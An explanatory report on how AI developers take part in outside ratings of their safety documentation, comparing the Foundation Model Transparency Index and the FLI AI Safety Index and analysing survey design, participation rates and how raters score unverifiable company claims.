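# How AI developers take part in outside grading of their safety documentation

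## Who grades AI developers' safety documentation and how developers take part

Companies that build large AI models publish safety documentation about the models' risks, the tests they ran and the safeguards they put in place. It comes mostly in two forms. A system card, which some developers call a model card, describes a particular model's capabilities, known failings and safety test results. A safety framework is a company-wide policy that names the dangerous capabilities the developer will test for and the measures it promises to take if a model has them. The European Union and California have begun to require some disclosure, but developers still control most of what reaches the public. Companies may report different things in different ways, so outsiders have no common format for comparing how careful they are.

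A rater is an outside body that grades AI developers against published criteria. Each criterion is an indicator, such as whether a company discloses the level of risk at which it would hold a model back, or whether it lets independent experts test a model before release. Some raters rely entirely on desk research, meaning their own search of public sources, while others ask the companies to help. A company that files a report or answers a survey for a rater is a participant, and whatever it hands over for grading is a submission, even if the same facts were already public. Participation can correct a rater's mistakes and bring out unpublished facts, but it can also earn a company credit simply for replying.

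### The two main indices

Researchers at Stanford, MIT and Princeton run the Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI), which first appeared in October 2023. A foundation model is a large model, trained on very broad data, that its developer and others adapt to many uses. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes the latest edition, from December 2025, which has 100 indicators. A company's score is the number of indicators it meets. Thirty-four indicators concern the resources that went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. The team writes a short definition for each indicator, notes on what would satisfy it and an example of a sufficient disclosure.

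The Foundation Model Transparency Index (FMTI) covers much more than safety. Its 100 indicators include electricity use, data licensing and the size of government contracts, and only about a quarter of them (those on risks, mitigations, monitoring after release and accountability) bear directly on safety. The FMTI team grades each company on one flagship model and collects the evidence in a transparency report that addresses every indicator for that model. In the published collection, Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), developers wrote seven of the reports and the FMTI team wrote six.

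The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from powerful technologies, publishes the AI Safety Index, or FLI index. The fourth edition, *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies. Institute staff gather evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities), governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts, most of them academics, then read the evidence and give each company a letter grade in the domains they know. The institute averages the experts' grades within each domain, then averages the domain grades to get the overall grade. Anthropic came first in 2026 with a C+, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

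A developer can therefore calculate how much meeting an indicator will add to its FMTI score, but not how it will affect its FLI grades. Disclosing the carbon emissions from training its model, for example, adds exactly one FMTI point. In the FLI index, experts grade whole domains, the institute sets no fixed weights within them, and each expert decides which evidence matters most, so a new disclosure might change one reviewer's grade considerably and another's not at all. The institute keeps the individual grades confidential, so a company cannot trace the effect afterwards either.

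### What a grade can measure

A grade may reflect what the public can read about a company, what the company actually does, or how willing it is to answer a rater's questions. These can differ, since a careful developer may publish little and a careless one may answer every questionnaire it receives. The value of participation therefore depends on which of the three the reader takes the grade to mean.

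The FMTI team sets out to measure only public disclosure. For example, a developer that trains its model on another firm's computers may not know how much energy the training took. Wan and colleagues still award the point if the developer says so and names the firm that has the figure. The point does not depend on using less energy. Taking part can itself increase disclosure, because the team publishes the developers' reports. In the 2024 edition, companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators, and several disclosed the computing power used for their flagship models. But a score earned this way reflects what a company will disclose in response to 100 specific requests, which may be much more than it publishes unprompted.

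The Future of Life Institute tries to grade conduct, meaning how responsibly companies develop and deploy their systems. A company's submission is more useful in some domains than in others. Much of the evidence on current harms comes from standard safety tests that outside researchers run themselves, so a company's answers add little. For whistleblowing rules, or controls on models that a company uses only internally, outsiders may have only leaks and the company's own word. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual company claims, that it has to assume official reports are truthful, and that poor transparency is hard to distinguish from poor practice. A survey answer therefore helps in grading conduct only to the extent that it is true, which the rater usually cannot check.

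The FLI grades also depend partly on whether a company answers the institute's survey, since survey engagement is one of the ten indicators under information sharing. The first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), counted this more openly by taking one grade step off companies that chose not to engage with the survey. Two of the six companies, xAI and Zhipu AI, answered it, and both received a C for transparency and communication, the best grade in that domain. The penalty does not explain the whole gap, because one step added to Anthropic's D+ would only make a C-, and the domain also covered lobbying and the public statements of company leaders. The panel gave xAI an F for risk assessment and found that it had published no substantive pre-release evaluations of its models, so its C for transparency and communication did not mean it had published a lot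 about safety.

There is a reasonable case for rewarding cooperation. A company that answers awkward questions from outsiders accepts a little accountability, and a rater with no legal powers has few other ways to encourage that. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2025) listed OpenAI's thorough engagement with the institute's survey among the reasons for the company's second place, along with the publication of its whistleblowing policy. But these are very different achievements. Employees and journalists can use a published policy whoever does the grading, while engagement with a survey mainly helps the rater, though it also serves the public when the rater publishes the answers.

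### Four forms of participation

Developers take part in four ways: they file reports, answer surveys, dispute draft scores and advise on the criteria.

Filing a report takes the most work. A company that files with the FMTI has to address all 100 indicators, which means collecting facts from several internal teams and clearing them for release. It also consults the researchers to decide which of its models counts as the flagship. In return, it presents its own evidence, in its own words, on every point the researchers will score.

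Answering a survey is a lighter way to take part. The Future of Life Institute's company survey covers facts that developers have not published, and in 2026 it had 35 questions on whistleblowing, outside testing, internal use of models and safety teams. The institute uses the answers to supplement its desk research and prints them in an appendix to its report. In 2024, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta responded only by referring the institute to material they had already published, and OpenAI declined to support the project.

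Companies can dispute their scores during a response phase, when they see the draft scores and may correct or contest them. In the FMTI's first year, this was the only way companies took part. The team scored ten companies from public sources, sent them the results to rebut and then published. The team has kept this step since, and in 2025 Wan and colleagues sent drafts to all 13 companies they graded, including the six that had filed nothing. Anthropic, for example, wrote no report that year but could still object to the one the researchers had written about it. The Future of Life Institute describes its own process in four steps (choosing indicators, choosing companies, collecting evidence and grading), none of which is a response phase.

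Developers' advice on the criteria is harder to see because no separate document records it. When the FMTI team rewrote its indicators for 2025, it made some of the changes partly after dialogue with companies. It had found that companies disclosed nothing on some topics, so it asked for the five largest sources of training data instead of every source. The same conversations led the team to give credit to companies that name a supplier who holds the missing information. Changes like these apply to every company in the index, whether or not it spoke to the team. AI researchers and an advisory board formally reviewed the new indicators. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) lists five board members, four of whom are university professors and one the head of a nonprofit. Developers have no seat on the board and influence the criteria through informal talks.

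### Grading from documents alone

Other raters don't need the companies' help. SaferAI, a nonprofit that specialises in AI risk management, rates companies' published safety frameworks and updated its ratings in July 2026. The four parts of its scheme cover how systematically a company identifies risks, whether it turns a vague tolerance for risk into measurable thresholds, what measures it commits to when a model crosses them, and who inside the company is responsible, with what independent oversight. Because the frameworks are public, any reader can check the ratings against them, and a company can improve its rating by publishing a better framework. However, reading a framework can't show whether the company follows it.

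SaferAI's work also feeds into the Future of Life Institute's index. SaferAI analyzed the safety frameworks for the July 2025 edition. In 2026 the institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but its own panel did all the scoring.

Partnership on AI, a nonprofit coalition, graded developers on a different subject, how well they report the effects of their models after release. According to AIhub's *Report on foundation model impacts released* (2026), Jacob Pratt and Albert Tanjaya assessed 13 providers using more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports. Their topics included how companies share usage information and report incidents.

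The two approaches overlap more than they appear to. The FLI index includes survey questions but relies mostly on desk research, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) also notes. In 2025, the FMTI's researchers prepared nearly half of its transparency reports themselves.

### Who has taken part

The table shows how many companies each rater invited to file a report or answer a survey, how many did so, and how many received a grade.

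| Edition | Invited | Took part | Graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMTI, October 2023 | none (response phase only) | none | 10 |
| FMTI, May 2024 | 19 | 14 | 14 |
| FMTI, December 2025 | 23 | 7 | 13 |
| FLI index, December 2024 | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| FLI index, July 2025 | 7 | 3 | 7 |
| FLI index, December 2025 | 8 | 5 | 8 |
| FLI index, July 2026 | 9 | 5 | 9 |

The latest FMTI edition came out in December 2025. At the start of December 2026, the Future of Life Institute still listed the summer edition of its own index as the current one.

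OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI answered the Future of Life Institute's survey for the July 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, while Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind and Meta did not (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index Survey Engagement*, 2025). The December 2025 edition graded eight companies (Future of Life Institute, *AI Safety Index*, 2025), and five of them answered the survey, according to Kulp's *It's 'kind of jarring'* (2025). Five companies also answered for the July 2026 edition: Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

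Among the companies that received a grade, almost the same proportion took part in each index. In 2025, 7 of 13 filed reports with the FMTI, and in 2026, 5 of 9 answered the FLI survey. The overall participation rates moved in opposite directions, but they have different bases. Stanford CRFM reports that the share of contacted companies that filed FMTI reports fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, while the share that answered the FLI survey rose from a third in the first edition to a little over half in the fourth. FLI surveys only companies that it will grade whether or not they respond, while the FMTI team contacts a wider group and drops some of those that decline.

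The fall in FMTI participation is still real. All seven companies that filed in 2025 (AI21 Labs, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta, OpenAI and Writer) had also filed in 2024, so the team gained no new participants even though it invited more companies. Anthropic and Mistral filed in 2024 but not in 2025. The team also changed how it treated companies that didn't file. In 2024 it graded only the companies that filed, but in 2025 it also wrote reports for six non-participants that it considered too significant to leave out: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Another ten companies received no grade. Wan and colleagues name nine of them, including Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia, which declined, and Zhipu AI, which never replied.

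Zhipu AI did not respond to the FMTI, but it answered the FLI survey in 2024, July 2025 and 2026. Several other companies also have mixed records. Google and Meta filed with the FMTI in both years but did not answer the July 2025 FLI survey. Anthropic stopped filing with the FMTI and had begun answering the FLI survey by July 2026. xAI has never filed an FMTI report, and it answered the first three FLI surveys but not the fourth. A company's willingness to take part seems to depend on the rater, the form of the request and the year.

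Companies that take part are hard to compare with companies that do not, because participants may score higher for two reasons. One is a participation effect, in which taking part itself raises a company's score, whatever its underlying practice. The other is a selection effect, in which the two groups already differed before anyone was invited. The top of the 2025 FMTI shows how hard these effects are to separate. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs took the first three places. All three wrote their own reports, but all three also sell mainly to other businesses, and companies of that kind scored well above average. The ranking alone is therefore not enough to determine how much the reports raised their scores.

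## Asking developers for information

The FMTI's 100 questions are open-ended, while the Future of Life Institute's survey is mostly multiple choice. The wording of a question affects the answers, and companies can answer some of the 2026 survey's questions favorably while giving very little information.

### The FMTI template

The FMTI team sent its latest invitations in late April 2025. Each company that agreed to report then settled on its flagship model with the team. According to Wan and colleagues, the guidance for this choice was to consider a combination of the resources spent on a model, its capabilities and its impact on society as of May 2025. For example, Amazon reported on Nova Premier and OpenAI on o3. Agreeing on the model first prevents a company from reporting on whichever one it has documented best.

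Companies then had four weeks to collect and clear their answers, and could ask for up to two more. Even so, one of the companies that declined said its team was too busy to prepare a report.

Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* prints each indicator's definition, notes and example alongside what OpenAI wrote. Indicator 24, on the chips used to train the model, runs as follows in slightly shortened form:

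| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Definition | Does the developer disclose the type and amount of the main hardware it used to build the model? |
| Notes | Give the number and type of chips, to one significant figure. Naming the hardware that the company generally uses earns no point, and neither does naming the hardware without the amount. Details of how the chips connect to each other are unnecessary. |
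| Example | "Our model was trained using 1000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs." |

OpenAI's entry for this indicator was "Not disclosed".

The notes matter more than the definition because they rule out answers that sound complete but aren't. Meta reported that training Llama 4 took 7.38 million hours of computing on H100 chips. That total could come from about 10,000 chips running for a month or 20,000 running for two weeks, so Meta had given the type of hardware but not the amount. A year earlier, it had given both (16,000 Nvidia A100s).

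Companies can also learn from the notes how little they need to disclose. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported using 768 Nvidia chips and 2,048 Google chips for an earlier model. In 2025, it reported using about 1,500 processors, roughly 60% of them from Nvidia. This did not lower its score, because the team asks for only one significant figure.

The example answers were new in 2025. Wan and colleagues credit them with making the reports more alike across companies, and found that IBM had copied the examples' format in almost every answer. This similarity makes reports easier to compare. An example does little harm when the answer is a number, because the company still has to supply its own. The risk is greater when the answer describes a process. The example for the indicator on data processing is a six-step list that begins with removing web formatting and duplicates, and many developers could adapt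 it to their own model without revealing much.

The team also urged companies to write self-contained answers instead of pointing to a privacy policy or system card, so IBM printed its risk test results by category in the report itself. Companies also used their answers to explain what they were withholding. Amazon acknowledged that it does not publicly disclose the information for 33 of the 100 indicators, and Google did the same for 30. Google sometimes gave a specific reason, for example that exact computing figures could help competitors work out its methods. These statements are more useful than blanks because they show that the company read the question and chose not to answer.

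### The FLI company survey

The Future of Life Institute e-mailed its latest survey to companies on April 20, 2026. The survey has 35 questions: 16 on whistleblowing (how employees can report wrongdoing or danger), seven on outside testing before release, three on the company's internal use of its own models, and nine on safety practices, frameworks and teams. The institute's description of its methods gives the correct total, but the survey's instructions give 34. The heading of the outside testing section still lists six questions, as in the previous edition, although the institute added one this year.

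Companies are asked to choose the option that best fits their current practice and to keep any explanations concise and factual. They may link to public documents, and they may skip any question that would be difficult or inconvenient to answer. They should send nothing confidential, because the institute plans to publish all responses in full after grading. Each company receives a personal link that staff can pass to colleagues.

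The printed instructions contain no deadline. The reviewers received the survey results on June 3, so companies had at most 44 days, about as long as the FMTI's six weeks (four plus two).

Publishing the answers in full lets employees, journalists and rival companies check them against what they know, which gives companies some reason to be accurate. But it also means the survey can't collect the facts that companies guard most closely. The institute could have collected those by promising secrecy, but readers would have had to trust grades based partly on hidden evidence.

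Published answers also need proofreading. One question was whether the company had released the same version of its model that it had put through its final safety tests. The answer printed for OpenAI is about Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, and matches Google DeepMind's answer word for word, presumably because of a copying error. The FMTI team sends each company its finished report for a last check before release, and a similar step would probably have caught the error.

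### Is the whistleblowing policy public?

The institute first asks in its survey whether the company has a whistleblowing policy that covers its frontier AI staff, and whether anyone can read it without logging in. Companies could decline to answer, report that they had no policy, or report that they had a private one and explain why it was private. They could also link to a public policy or choose "No changes since last year", two options that are missing from the printed list but appear in the companies' answers.

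OpenAI and Anthropic linked to public policies. Meta reported a private policy, which it shares with its staff and summarizes in its public code of conduct. Google DeepMind and Z.ai chose "No changes since last year".

Asking about "the policy" can cause confusion when a developer has more than one, as Anthropic's answer shows. Anthropic linked to its rules for reporting breaches of its safety framework and said it also has an internal whistleblowing policy covering violations of law and of company policies more broadly. The section's remaining questions cover matters such as whom the policy protects and which forms of retaliation it prohibits. Anthropic answered many of them, but a reader cannot tell which policy each answer describes.

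A "prefer not to answer" option is useful in principle because it distinguishes a refusal from a blank, which may mean no, don't know, not applicable or no comment. In this survey, however, choosing it skips the entire whistleblowing section. A company that objects to one question must either skip the other 15 as well or leave that one blank, which leaves its reason unclear. None of the five respondents chose the option.

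Choosing "No changes since last year" also skips the section, so the 2026 appendix has no whistleblowing answers from Google DeepMind or Z.ai. The option saves companies time, which may help persuade them to respond again, but it can hide large differences between them. In its December 2025 edition, the Future of Life Institute praised Google DeepMind for sharing details of its whistleblowing policy and advised Z.ai to establish one. A reader of the 2026 answers alone can't see that difference. "Last year" is also vague, because the institute published two editions in 2025.

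A better way to save companies time would be to send them their previous answers and ask them to confirm or correct each one. The new edition would then contain a full set of answers, and the institute would have a dated confirmation of each.

### What ties do outside evaluators have to the company?

In December 2025 the institute's reviewers complained that external reviewers of AI models were not truly independent. In the survey's new question for 2026, the institute therefore asked companies to describe their relationship with each organization that had tested their model before release, including financial ties, governance ties (such as a seat on the board) and whether the tester depended on the company commercially.

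The institute added a question about ties to testers but did not revise the preceding question, which asks whether the company commissioned tests from "independent (no financial/governance ties to your company)" organizations. Taken literally, this excludes paid testers, so companies would have no ties to report under the new question. Companies ignored the restriction. Google DeepMind listed three outside testers and then explained that it pays for evaluations.

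A second problem with the new question is that companies tick every description that applies "across your listed evaluators", so one set of boxes covers the whole group. If a company has five testers and ticks "no financial ties", the tick could refer to any of them. The institute offers a text box for explaining the differences, but it is optional.

OpenAI used the box to sort its testers by name. It listed the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the UK AI Security Institute and the nonprofit METR as free of financial ties, governance ties and material commercial dependence. It listed three other organizations (Irregular, Apollo Research and SecureBio) only as free of governance ties. This is much more informative than ticked boxes would have been, but it still has gaps:

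- OpenAI did not describe the financial ties of the three other organizations.
- Two further testers that it had named in the previous answer, Gray Swan and FAR.AI, appear on none of the lists.
- METR appears on all of them, although OpenAI had just explained that METR chose not to evaluate this model directly.

OpenAI also said that it gives all its testers free credits for its models and does not regard these as a financial incentive. That may be reasonable, since the testers mainly spend the credits on the tests. But the institute had let companies decide what counts as a tie, so another company could count the same credits differently.

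Google DeepMind answered that it checks each tester's independence and that its payments do not depend on what the tester concludes, but it did not discuss its testers individually. Anthropic and Meta had also named outside testers, but both left the question about ties blank.

A table with one row for each tester would fix most of this. Companies would still struggle to report commercial dependence, because whether a contract is material to a small testing firm depends on the firm's other income, which the company may not know. The rater should ask the testers about that.

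### How the form of a question affects the answer

Multiple-choice questions are quick to answer, and the answers are easy to compare. But many of the survey's questions visibly list their options from worst to best, so respondents can see which answer looks strongest. The question on whistleblowing investigations offers three options: investigators need management's approval to start, they can start on their own, or they can both start and hire outside experts without approval. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all chose the last.

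All three answers may be true, but OpenAI's answer to another question suggests that companies sometimes choose a higher option than their policies justify. The institute asked whether a company's whistleblowing policy protects employees who go to outsiders, such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups, when internal channels fail. OpenAI selected "Full", the highest option, and added a note that its policy specifically protects disclosures to government enforcement agencies, which covers regulators but not journalists or civil-society groups.

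Shuffling the options would not help much, because anyone can tell that more protection is better than less, and the institute reprints a similar questionnaire in every edition. A visible ranking can also be useful, since a company drafting a whistleblowing policy can treat the options as a list of good practices. A rater can keep that benefit and still discourage inflated answers by asking for the sentence in the policy that supports the choice. The FMTI team shows companies the standard just as openly, but to meet an indicator like the one for training chips, a company has to state a fact about its model.

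Free-text questions let companies describe arrangements that a list of preset answers would miss, but also let them answer only the parts they like. The institute asked for each safety research team's name, mission and approximate number of technical staff. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta named teams but gave no numbers. Only Z.ai gave a number, "10+". If the number of staff matters, it needs a separate question.

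Companies can also use free-text answers for publicity. At the end of the survey, they could clarify their answers or add information about their policies. OpenAI used this space to write about mental health tests, a $2 million research grant program, four sets of policy proposals and its bug bounty. Some of this is relevant to safety, but most of it has little to do with the institute's questions.

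The institute also asked how far companies had put their published safety frameworks into practice. Google DeepMind answered that it had fully implemented its framework. Anthropic and Meta chose "substantially implemented", and OpenAI chose "implementation in progress". Each company judged itself against its own framework by its own standard, so these answers do not show that Google DeepMind is ahead. A strict company could rate itself lower than a lenient one that had done less.

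The option that Anthropic and Meta chose also required them to name the parts they had not yet implemented and say when they expected to finish. Neither company named any such parts in its published answers. It would be more useful to list the commitments in a company's framework and ask for the date each took effect.

The institute asked each company about outside testing of its most capable public model, but the institute's printed list of those models was out of date. The list named GPT-5 for OpenAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google DeepMind, while the companies answered about GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

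This uncertainty affected at least one answer. When asked whether it had released the same version that it tested, Google DeepMind chose the option for companies that changed the model after testing and described the changes in their documentation. It explained that it had made very minor changes to 3.1 Pro and had not mentioned them in that model's summary, but that its fuller report on the earlier 3.0 Pro, which it regarded as its last "new" flagship, met the requirement. Google DeepMind was open about this, but for 3.1 Pro the accurate choice seems to be the next option down, for changes that the documentation does not describe. The FMTI team avoids this problem by agreeing on the model in advance.

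Requiring a public document for every answer would defeat the purpose of a survey about unpublished facts, but making documents entirely optional can leave answers hard to check. On a question about emergency plans, Z.ai ticked all five listed elements, including a full live drill within the past year, and attached nothing. Anthropic ticked none and sent links to three sources, leaving the reader to search them for the answer. The rater could ask for both a direct answer and a link to the relevant page, and have companies write "no public document" where none exists. It would then know which claims rest only on the company's word.

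Very short deadlines encourage companies to paste in old text because nobody has time to approve anything new, while long ones let answers become outdated. Four weeks, with an extension on request, seems a sensible compromise, provided that the rater also sets the date for which the answers should be true.

Neither rater requires a named person to vouch for the answers. The FMTI paper thanks the employees who took part but says this implies no endorsement. The institute prints only company names, and because its link can be shared, several people may have written different parts. Requiring a senior executive's formal signature would make a false answer more serious, but it would also involve more lawyers, and fewer companies might reply. Asking for the name and job title of the person who checked the answers is a smaller demand, and it gives the rater someone to contact when two answers conflict.

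### A specimen request

A request about outside testing that avoids most of these faults could read:

In a sample questionnaire about outside safety testing of Model X, released on March 3, the developer answers for that model only, as it stood on the release date. The developer lists every outside organization that tested the model for dangerous capabilities before release, paid or unpaid, or writes "none". For each organization, it gives the risks tested for, the dates of access, any money, free use of its models or other thing of value it provided and what that was for, any shares or board seats that either holds in the other, and whether the organization may publish its findings without the developer's approval. After each answer, the developer links to the page of a public document that supports it or writes "no public document". It leaves nothing blank, writing "not known", "not applicable"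 or "withheld" where needed, and gives a reason for anything withheld. Its answers from the last edition are attached, and it confirms or corrects them for each organization that appears again. It also gives the name and job title of the person who checked the answers. The developer has four weeks to reply, can ask for up to two more, and is told to send nothing confidential. All answers are published in full, after the developer has received a proof to check.

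## Scoring what developers submit

Some of what a developer sends a rater is already public, and the rater can score it like any other evidence. Other facts, such as the cost of training a model or the terms of a private whistleblowing policy, reach the rater only through the submission. The rater needs a rule for whether these facts count and how much proof the developer must supply.

### Four rules for unpublished facts

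Under the strictest rule, the rater gives no credit for submissions and counts only what was public before it began work. SaferAI grades safety frameworks this way, and the FMTI team used the same rule in 2023. Any reader can check such a score, and a company that wants a better one has to publish the facts where its customers and critics can see them. The drawback is that a careful company that publishes little scores no better than a careless one that publishes equally little.

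A rater can instead give credit once the fact is published, even if the rater publishes it. The FMTI team adopted this rule for its second edition, as Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues explain in *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). An FMTI report may therefore be the only place where such a fact appears. In its 2025 FMTI report, IBM put the cost of building its Granite 3 8B model at $10 million, including $4 million for data processing and $2 million for the final training run. Wan and colleagues point out that outsiders would find such a figure very difficult to estimate.

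The rater can also score evidence it sees in confidence and publish only the score, much as credit rating agencies study a borrower's private forecasts and publish a grade. Neither index does this. This approach lets companies share more because the evidence stays private. But readers can't tell whether a point was earned or given as a favor, which is a serious weakness in a rater that depends on companies' goodwill.

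Finally, a rater can choose to credit a statement only if the company backs it with a document that existed before the rater asked, such as a policy, a contract with a tester or a dated test log. The rater can publish the document, or keep it private and publish only the fact it supports.

The Future of Life Institute also gives credit for answers once they are published, although its reviewers see them before the public does. IBM earns its FMTI point just by telling the public what its model cost, but the Institute's index scores conduct, so a private whistleblowing policy should earn credit there only if it exists and protects people. Publishing the company's description of the policy does not show that the description is accurate.

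### One fact scored four ways

Suppose a developer tells a rater that in February its safety team halted the internal rollout of a new model for two weeks, after the model failed a test. Nobody outside the company knew about the halt. One of the rater's indicators, worth one point, is whether the safety team has ever stopped a rollout.

| Rule | Score if the claim is true | Score if the claim is false | What readers can check |
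|---|---|---|---|
| No credit | 0 | 0 | All the evidence behind the score |
| Credit once published | 1 if the developer agrees to publication, otherwise 0 | 1, unless someone who knows better objects | The claim, but not the event |
| Credit on the rater's word | 1 | 1 | Nothing |
| Credit only with documents | 1 if the developer supplies the test log and the order to stop, otherwise 0 | 0, unless the documents are forged or misleading | The documents, if the rater publishes them |

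A rater that gives no credit for unproven claims never rewards a false one, but it also denies credit to a developer that really did stop a rollout and can't prove it. A rater that takes developers at their word can reward false claims. Publishing the credit deters some of these claims because employees can see them and object, although an engineer who does so risks losing their job.

Asking for documents comes closest to separating the true claim from the false one, but a small company that halted the rollout in a phone call has no log to show. A large one may have a log that its lawyers won't release because it describes how the model could help someone do harm. For an event like this, a sensible rater would publish the claim, ask to see the log in confidence and tell readers whether it had seen one.

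### What the raters check

In 2025 two members of the FMTI team independently scored all 13 companies on each of the 100 indicators. They agreed on 89.4% of the 1,300 scores, the highest rate in any edition, and settled the other 138 by discussion. This shows that the team applies its criteria consistently, but it is not evidence that the submissions are true, since two scorers who read the same false figure will both award the point.

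Raters can catch some errors with arithmetic. The 7.38 million chip hours that Meta reported for Llama 4, at up to 700 watts per chip, come to about 5.2 million kilowatt-hours. Meta's estimate that the training emitted 1,999 tons of carbon dioxide works out to 0.39 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, close to the average for US electricity, so the two figures are consistent. But Meta probably calculated the emissions from the chip hours, in which case the match shows only that it did the arithmetic correctly.

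The Future of Life Institute has to take more on trust, because it wants to know what companies do. Its ratings of whistleblowing policies illustrate the problem. Institute staff rate each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, most of them drawn from international standards, and give the results to the reviewers as evidence. They use public documents and survey answers, and score a 0 wherever they find no information. These were the averages in July 2026 for the five companies that scored at least 1:

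| Company | Average | Evidence listed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 5.7 | Published policy |
| Google DeepMind | 5.6 | Survey answers |
| OpenAI | 5.4 | Published policy |
| Meta | 4.7 | Published harassment policy and survey answers |
| xAI | 1.0 | Survey answers from the previous edition |

Google DeepMind's private policy therefore scored slightly higher than OpenAI's public one. The difference was largest on whether a company protects employees who responsibly go to the media after other channels have failed, where Google DeepMind received 10, OpenAI 5 and Anthropic 0. OpenAI had rated its own protection as "Full", but the staff could read its policy and gave it half marks. For Google DeepMind they had only the company's description. Publishing a policy can therefore lower a company's score, because raters can check the company's claims against the text.

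Google DeepMind lost points for keeping its policy private. It received 2 for how easily people can find the policy, while OpenAI received 10, and the low score reduced Google DeepMind's average for reporting channels by one point. The institute also has a separate indicator for the transparency of whistleblowing policies. But neither penalty corrects for the possibility that the description is too favorable. A simple remedy would be to cap the score, for example at 5 out of 10, for any protection that the staff can't read in the company's own policy.

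Old answers raise a similar problem, since xAI's rating is based on what it wrote for the December 2025 edition. An answer that nobody has confirmed for the current edition should probably stop counting.

Graders can also check a company's account of its rules against evidence of its behavior. The institute called the quality scores for Meta's private whistleblowing policy reasonable, but reported that Meta undermined them by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement (a contract that forbids someone to criticize the company) and otherwise suppressing dissent. Meta received a D+ for governance and accountability. Its survey answers may have been accurate, but a good written policy is less useful to an employee who has seen the company pursue a critic.

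This correction works for whistleblowing because disputes between companies and their employees often reach the courts or the press. It works much less well for claims like Anthropic's and Meta's that they have "substantially implemented" their safety frameworks, because a journalist is unlikely to find out whether a company runs every test on schedule. Anthropic's framework provides for a roughly annual third-party review of whether the company followed its main procedures, but not of whether the results were safe. The institute found no internal or external audit function in the frameworks of Meta or Google DeepMind, although Google DeepMind had claimed full implementation.

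Raters could also ask the outside organizations that test models, but these are not always free to answer. OpenAI told the institute that testers may publish what they find on a released model, but that their pre-release results are confidential unless OpenAI approves. Both OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over what their system cards or model cards report about outside tests. A rater that wants independent confirmation would need the developer to let testers share confidential results with it, and could reasonably ask for this in the survey.

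### Does scoring the answers punish candor?

A company that admits a weakness gives reviewers something to criticize. OpenAI disclosed that its model was in broad internal use before outside safety testing finished. The institute listed this among the industry's failings and advised OpenAI to evaluate safety risks before broad internal use. The evidence for Anthropic and Google DeepMind does not include the timing of outside testing, and neither company received that advice.

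The institute called OpenAI the only company to disclose this timing, but its own evidence also covers Meta, whose outside tests finished before broad internal use. If so, Meta got no recognition for its better practice, while OpenAI, with the worse one, received a public recommendation. A company reading the report might conclude that leaving the question blank is safer.

Payments to testers produced a similar result. The institute named Google DeepMind and OpenAI for less independent testing because they offered testers money, which both had disclosed. It criticized the remaining companies only as a group, for saying little about their testers' independence and freedom to publish. The institute also advised OpenAI to commit to notifying authorities when a model crosses a risk threshold. Reviewers could have based that advice on OpenAI's published framework rather than its answers, so it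 is weaker evidence that candor hurt the company.

OpenAI's grades seem to have suffered little. It received a C+ for risk assessment, the same as Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the institute ranked it first in that domain, partly for the variety of its outside testing. Much of the evidence for that variety came from OpenAI's detailed answers, which named the testers and described what kind of access they had and for how long. OpenAI's openness about its testing drew both praise and criticism, and the praise apparently counted for more.

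At the bottom of the scale, admitting to a lack of outside testing made no visible difference to a developer's grade. Z.ai told the institute that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, and it received an F for risk assessment, the lowest grade available. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Mistral, which had not answered the survey and had no public record of such testing, also received Fs. xAI, which had not answered the survey either but had published some results of its own tests, received a D-.

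The usual reply to the worry about candor is that a blank should score no higher than a bad answer. Suppose a reviewer scores the timing of outside tests from 0 to 10, giving 10 to a company that finishes them before broad internal use and 4 to one that finishes them afterwards. If the reviewer gives companies the benefit of the doubt and scores a blank as 5, the company with the worse practice scores higher by leaving the question blank. If a blank scores 4 or less, that company loses no points by answering truthfully. The staff ratings of whistleblowing policies already work this way, since missing information scores 0.

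The economist Paul Milgrom set out a more general version of the argument in *Good News and Bad News* (1981). If buyers assume the worst about any product whose seller stays quiet, the seller with the best product speaks up first. Buyers then think less of those who remain silent, so the next best seller speaks up too, and so on until only the worst has anything to gain from silence. The argument assumes that sellers can withhold the truth but can't lie.

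Survey answers do not meet this condition, because a company can simply claim the better practice. In the example above, a company that falsely says its outside tests finished early scores 10 instead of 4. If its score falls to 0 when the rater finds out, lying raises its expected score unless the chance of discovery is at least 60%. Real companies also risk their reputation and possibly lawsuits, so few are likely to decide based on the score alone. But a heavier penalty for silence puts more pressure on a company to lie if it would otherwise have left the question blank. A rater that increases this penalty should therefore also check more of the answers.

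The FMTI mostly avoids the problem because it scores disclosure. In 2024, several companies earned credit by clarifying that they used no human labor to create training data. But a few indicators depend on what the company does. Mistral kept the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) of its 2025 flagship model private. This was clear to the public, but Mistral still did not get the point for open weights.

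### Credit for facts that someone else holds

Since 2025, a developer that lacks a piece of information has also been able to earn an FMTI point by naming the party that has it. The team generally awards the point too if a contract forbids the developer to disclose the information, as long as the developer is clear about that obligation.

Giving a developer a zero for not disclosing a fact it never had would treat the developer as if it were hiding something. Naming whoever holds the fact also lets journalists and regulators know whom to ask.

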